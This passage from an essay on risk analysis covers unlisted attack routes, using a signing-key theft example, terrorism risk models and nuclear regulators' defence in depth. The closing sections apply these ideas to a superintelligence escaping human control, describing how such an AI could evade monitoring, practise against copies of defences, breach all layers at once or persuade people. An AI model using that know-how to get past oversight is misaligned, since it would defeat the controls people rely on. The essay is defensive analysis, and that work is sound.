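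Comparing two designs is less reliable, because they may differ in their unlisted routes. Suppose the present design has a P_K of 0.059 and a P_U of 0.05, and a new design, with the key in a specialised chip, has a P_K of 0.03. The new design is safer only if its P_U is below about 0.078. At 0.10, its total risk is 0.127, compared with 0.106 for the present design. New designs tend to have more undiscovered faults, as the early rockets did, so a tree will often understate their risk. The comparison is more reliable when the designs share most of their parts, because they then share most of their unlisted routes.

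### Attackers who know more than the analyst

A fix can even make things worse if attackers respond to it. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, criticised a formula the US Department of Homeland Security used, which multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the damage. Experts on the defending side supply the numbers, but attackers act on their own information. An attacker who reads the experts' ranking might avoid the attacks at the top because he expects the defender to be ready for them. Another might trust the ranking and choose the top attack, in which case a random ranking would have predicted his choice just as well.

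In one of their invented examples, the experts look at past attacks of two types.

| | Type A succeeded | Type B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Type B works about twice as well as type A for both groups. Type A has the better overall record only because elite attackers mostly chose it. A defender who sees only the totals will therefore strengthen the defences against type A. If this pushes attackers towards type B, their success rate roughly doubles.

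Secrecy does not solve the problem. In another example, plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B has 60%, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both to 200,000 each. If the attacker goes for the likelier plan, defending against B is the better choice and saves 540,000 lives on average. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't. Defending against B still saves 540,000, while splitting the defences saves 576,000.

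Brown and Cox add that the defender is safest when the attacker can research both plans, because the attacker will not attack if neither would work. This seems to be a mistake. An attack becomes less likely, but every attack succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 0.6 to 0.72. Research therefore makes the attacker more dangerous, and a superintelligence would presumably research its plans thoroughly.

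The formula's defenders replied in the same journal. In *Letter to the Editor*, Ezell and Collins (2011) objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that the proposed alternatives would work at full scale. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that analysts can't take account of knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim. Both answers are right, but they don't show how often the formula misleads in practice or that the alternatives would work at full scale.

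They recommend robust optimisation instead. The defender writes down the whole range of probabilities that could be true, then chooses the defence whose worst result is least bad. Their examples still require someone to list plans A and B, so the method as illustrated does not cover unlisted plans. The signing-key company can extend it by treating P_U as the uncertain number. Suppose the company can afford either the two repairs or an alarm on unusual use of the key, and the alarm would stop half of all thieves before they did harm, whatever route they had taken. The table gives the probability of a harmful theft.

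| | P_U = 0 | P_U = 0.05 | P_U = 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.059 | 0.106 | 0.87 |
| Close the bribery and server routes | 0.020 | 0.069 | 0.86 |
| Install the alarm | 0.029 | 0.053 | 0.43 |

The repairs are slightly better if the tree is complete, and the alarm is better if P_U is above about 0.02. A company that doesn't know P_U should buy the alarm. A more skilled attacker might evade the alarm more often, but with P_U at 0.86 the alarm would still beat the repairs even if it stopped only one thief in 100.

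### Branches that cover everything

Analysts can make a tree exhaustive by splitting each possibility into the case where a condition holds and the case where it doesn't. A thief who gets the signing key either takes it from a stored copy or gets it another way. A stored copy is either on the company's premises or somewhere else. Every route falls under one of these branches, and the warehouse backup belongs under "somewhere else" even if everyone has forgotten it.

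The drawback is that these branches are vague. Nobody has records of how often thieves find keys "somewhere else", and the experiments on car faults and diagnoses suggest that people will assign too little probability to such a broad category. If the analyst replaces it with a list of places, that list can also be incomplete, which leaves unlisted risk inside the branch.

Joseph Carlsmith's model of AI risk has the same limitation. Each of its conditions either holds or doesn't, so the model leaves out no possibility at that level. But the probability that an AI would succeed if it tried to seize power depends on a whole attack tree, and most of the routes in that tree are unlisted.

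Exhaustive branches are still worth drawing. Analysts who have to write a number beside "somewhere else" will notice if they give it zero, and the label suggests a useful task, searching for other copies of the key.

### Steps that every route needs

If every route includes a certain step, defenders can guard that step without knowing the routes. But the assumption that every route includes it also covers unlisted routes, and it may be true only of the routes the analyst can imagine.

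One way to test such a claim is to try to describe the attacker succeeding without the step. If the description contradicts itself, the step is part of the goal, but if it is merely far-fetched, the claim depends on what the analyst can imagine. "The thief has to break into the server" fails the test because he could steal the warehouse backup instead. If the attacker's real aim is to run malicious code on customers' computers, he doesn't need the signing key, because he could slip the code into a genuine update before the company signs it. The claim that the code has to run on customers' computers does pass, because it only restates the goal.

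The steps that pass tend to come late, when little time is left to stop the attack, and they may happen somewhere the defender doesn't control. The guard can also have weaknesses. For example, a program that blocks suspicious code on customers' computers may contain an undiscovered flaw. The program is still an improvement, because the company can concentrate its testing on it instead of on an unknown number of routes.

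### How nuclear regulators handle unknown failures

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to decide whether reactors are safe enough even though their risk analyses are incomplete. NRC (1999) called incompleteness the principal weakness of probabilistic risk assessment. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), usually called NUREG-1855, sets out how the commission and plant owners should deal with incompleteness.

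NRC separates known gaps in an analysis from unknown ones. A nuclear plant's analysis may leave out earthquakes, for instance, or accidents while the reactor is shut down. For a known gap like these, the owner can either extend the analysis or assume the worst credible case and show that it would hardly change the total risk. NRC says that these methods work only for known gaps, and that unknown ways of failing "cannot be addressed analytically".

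NRC's *Web-based Course on NUREG-1855* (2017) cites the Davis-Besse plant, where boric acid had badly corroded the top of the reactor vessel. In some cases engineers knew that acid was leaking but greatly underestimated the corrosion, because their assumptions about the leak were wrong. A risk analysis built on those assumptions would have missed the danger.

The NRC therefore calls its decisions "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based", meaning calculated risk is only one of the things it considers. An owner who wants to change a plant must also preserve its safety margins and defence in depth, and monitor the results. The NRC relies on these three requirements to cover unknown failures.

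Defence in depth means having several independent layers of protection. NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, a guide for owners who propose such changes, describes four of them:

- a robust design that makes trouble unlikely to start
- systems that keep trouble from damaging the reactor core
- a containment that holds in radioactive material if the core is damaged
- protection for the public, such as building in thinly populated areas and planning evacuations

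The later layers can work even if nobody foresaw how the accident would begin. Engineers design the containment to withstand a complete break of the largest pipe in the cooling system, whatever the cause. Owners may use a risk analysis to help show that a change leaves the layers in balance, but it can't be their only evidence.

Reactor rules from March 2026 go further. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), an owner's safety case may not depend exclusively on one feature, "no matter how robust". In *Part 53*, a review of these rules, the advocacy group Breakthrough Institute objects that such limits reflect old assumptions about reactors and that the amount of defense in depth should depend on uncertainty and risk. A fixed rule can be wasteful where a design is simple and well understood, but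 a risk analysis is a poor guide to how much protection is needed against the risks it omits.

Safety margins are easier to quantify. In a 2013 draft of NUREG-1855, NRC treated a calculated risk as "well below" a limit if it was lower by about a factor of ten, and then asked for less justification. If the signing-key company cut P_K to 0.01 against its limit of 0.10, P_U could be as high as 0.09. That margin would cover a gap proportionally almost as large as the one for the early Soyuz rockets, and it resembles the allowances NASA's analysts proposed. It would be far too small to cover a P_U of 0.86.

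### Layers around the signing key

Layers of defense can cover that case. Suppose the company improves its alarm until it stops nine thieves in ten. It also has customers' computers check each update against a public list of genuine ones, which stops nine in ten of the thieves who get past the alarm. Even if the key is certain to be stolen, the probability of harm is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the company can meet its limit of 0.10 without knowing P_U.

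An attack tree helps show where such layers are missing. The analyst sets a node's probability to 1, without saying how the attacker got that far, and recalculates. In the original tree, defeating the second login check raises the probability of the credentials branch only to 0.2, because the thief still needs a password. Defeating the server raises the probability of losing the key to 1, which shows that no further layer protects the key. This method works even when P_U is unknown, because the analyst assumes that an unlisted route worked.

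But the calculation needs reliable figures for the layers, and people can overlook ways round an alarm just as they overlook ways to steal a key. The layers must also fail independently. If there is a 5% chance that the attacker finds one flaw that disables both, the probability of harm rises from 0.01 to about 0.06. NRC warns about such common causes and recommends equipment that works on different principles or comes from different manufacturers.

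In a power station, common causes are mostly things like bad maintenance or an earthquake, but an attacker can look for one. The reactor rules of 2026 do not require owners to design plants against attack by an enemy of the United States, so the commission's approach to unknown failures mainly covers accidents.

### When the first failure is permanent

NUREG-1855 tells regulators to deal with missing risks partly through monitoring, feedback and corrective action. This works when a failure is survivable or gives a warning, as the corrosion at Davis-Besse did. If a superintelligence could permanently escape human control, defenders could not recover from the escape. They could learn only from earlier signs, and an attacker that understood the monitoring would try not to produce any. Monitoring would still help if it caught the attack in progress and somebody could stop it in time.

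Safety margins protect against an attacker who only tries harder, such as one guessing a password that is far longer than necessary. They do little against an attacker who finds a route that avoids the obstacle. The exception is a margin on something the goal itself requires, such as reaching every inhabited island to kill everyone.

Layers also lose some of their value against an attacker that can anticipate them. Unlike a failing pump, an attacker can wait until it has a way through every layer and then break through them all at once. It may be able to practise on copies of the alarm and the update checker until both fail. Using different kinds of layer makes this harder, especially if some are physical or need the agreement of people who don't know one another. Unpredictable changes, such as replacing the key at random times, also help. The defender can do all this without foreseeing the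 attack, but a sufficiently capable attacker may still discover the arrangements or persuade the people.

A step that is truly part of the goal remains a good place for a defence, because an attacker cannot plan a way around it and can only try to overcome the defence. If the step comes at the very end, though, there is only one chance to stop the attack there.

The most dependable repair may be to limit the damage from the first failure and make it easier to recover. Brown and Cox wanted governments to spend less effort guessing where terrorists would strike and more on infrastructure that keeps working or recovers after an attack. The signing-key company could give each product its own key, so that a theft would expose only that product, and it could prepare a way to replace stolen keys. An AI developer could similarly keep a new system away from equipment and decisions where a failure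 would be irreversible. Both precautions help against routes that nobody has listed, as long as the separation holds. An attacker who can cross from one product to the next, or from one computer network to all the others, can still cause a total failure.
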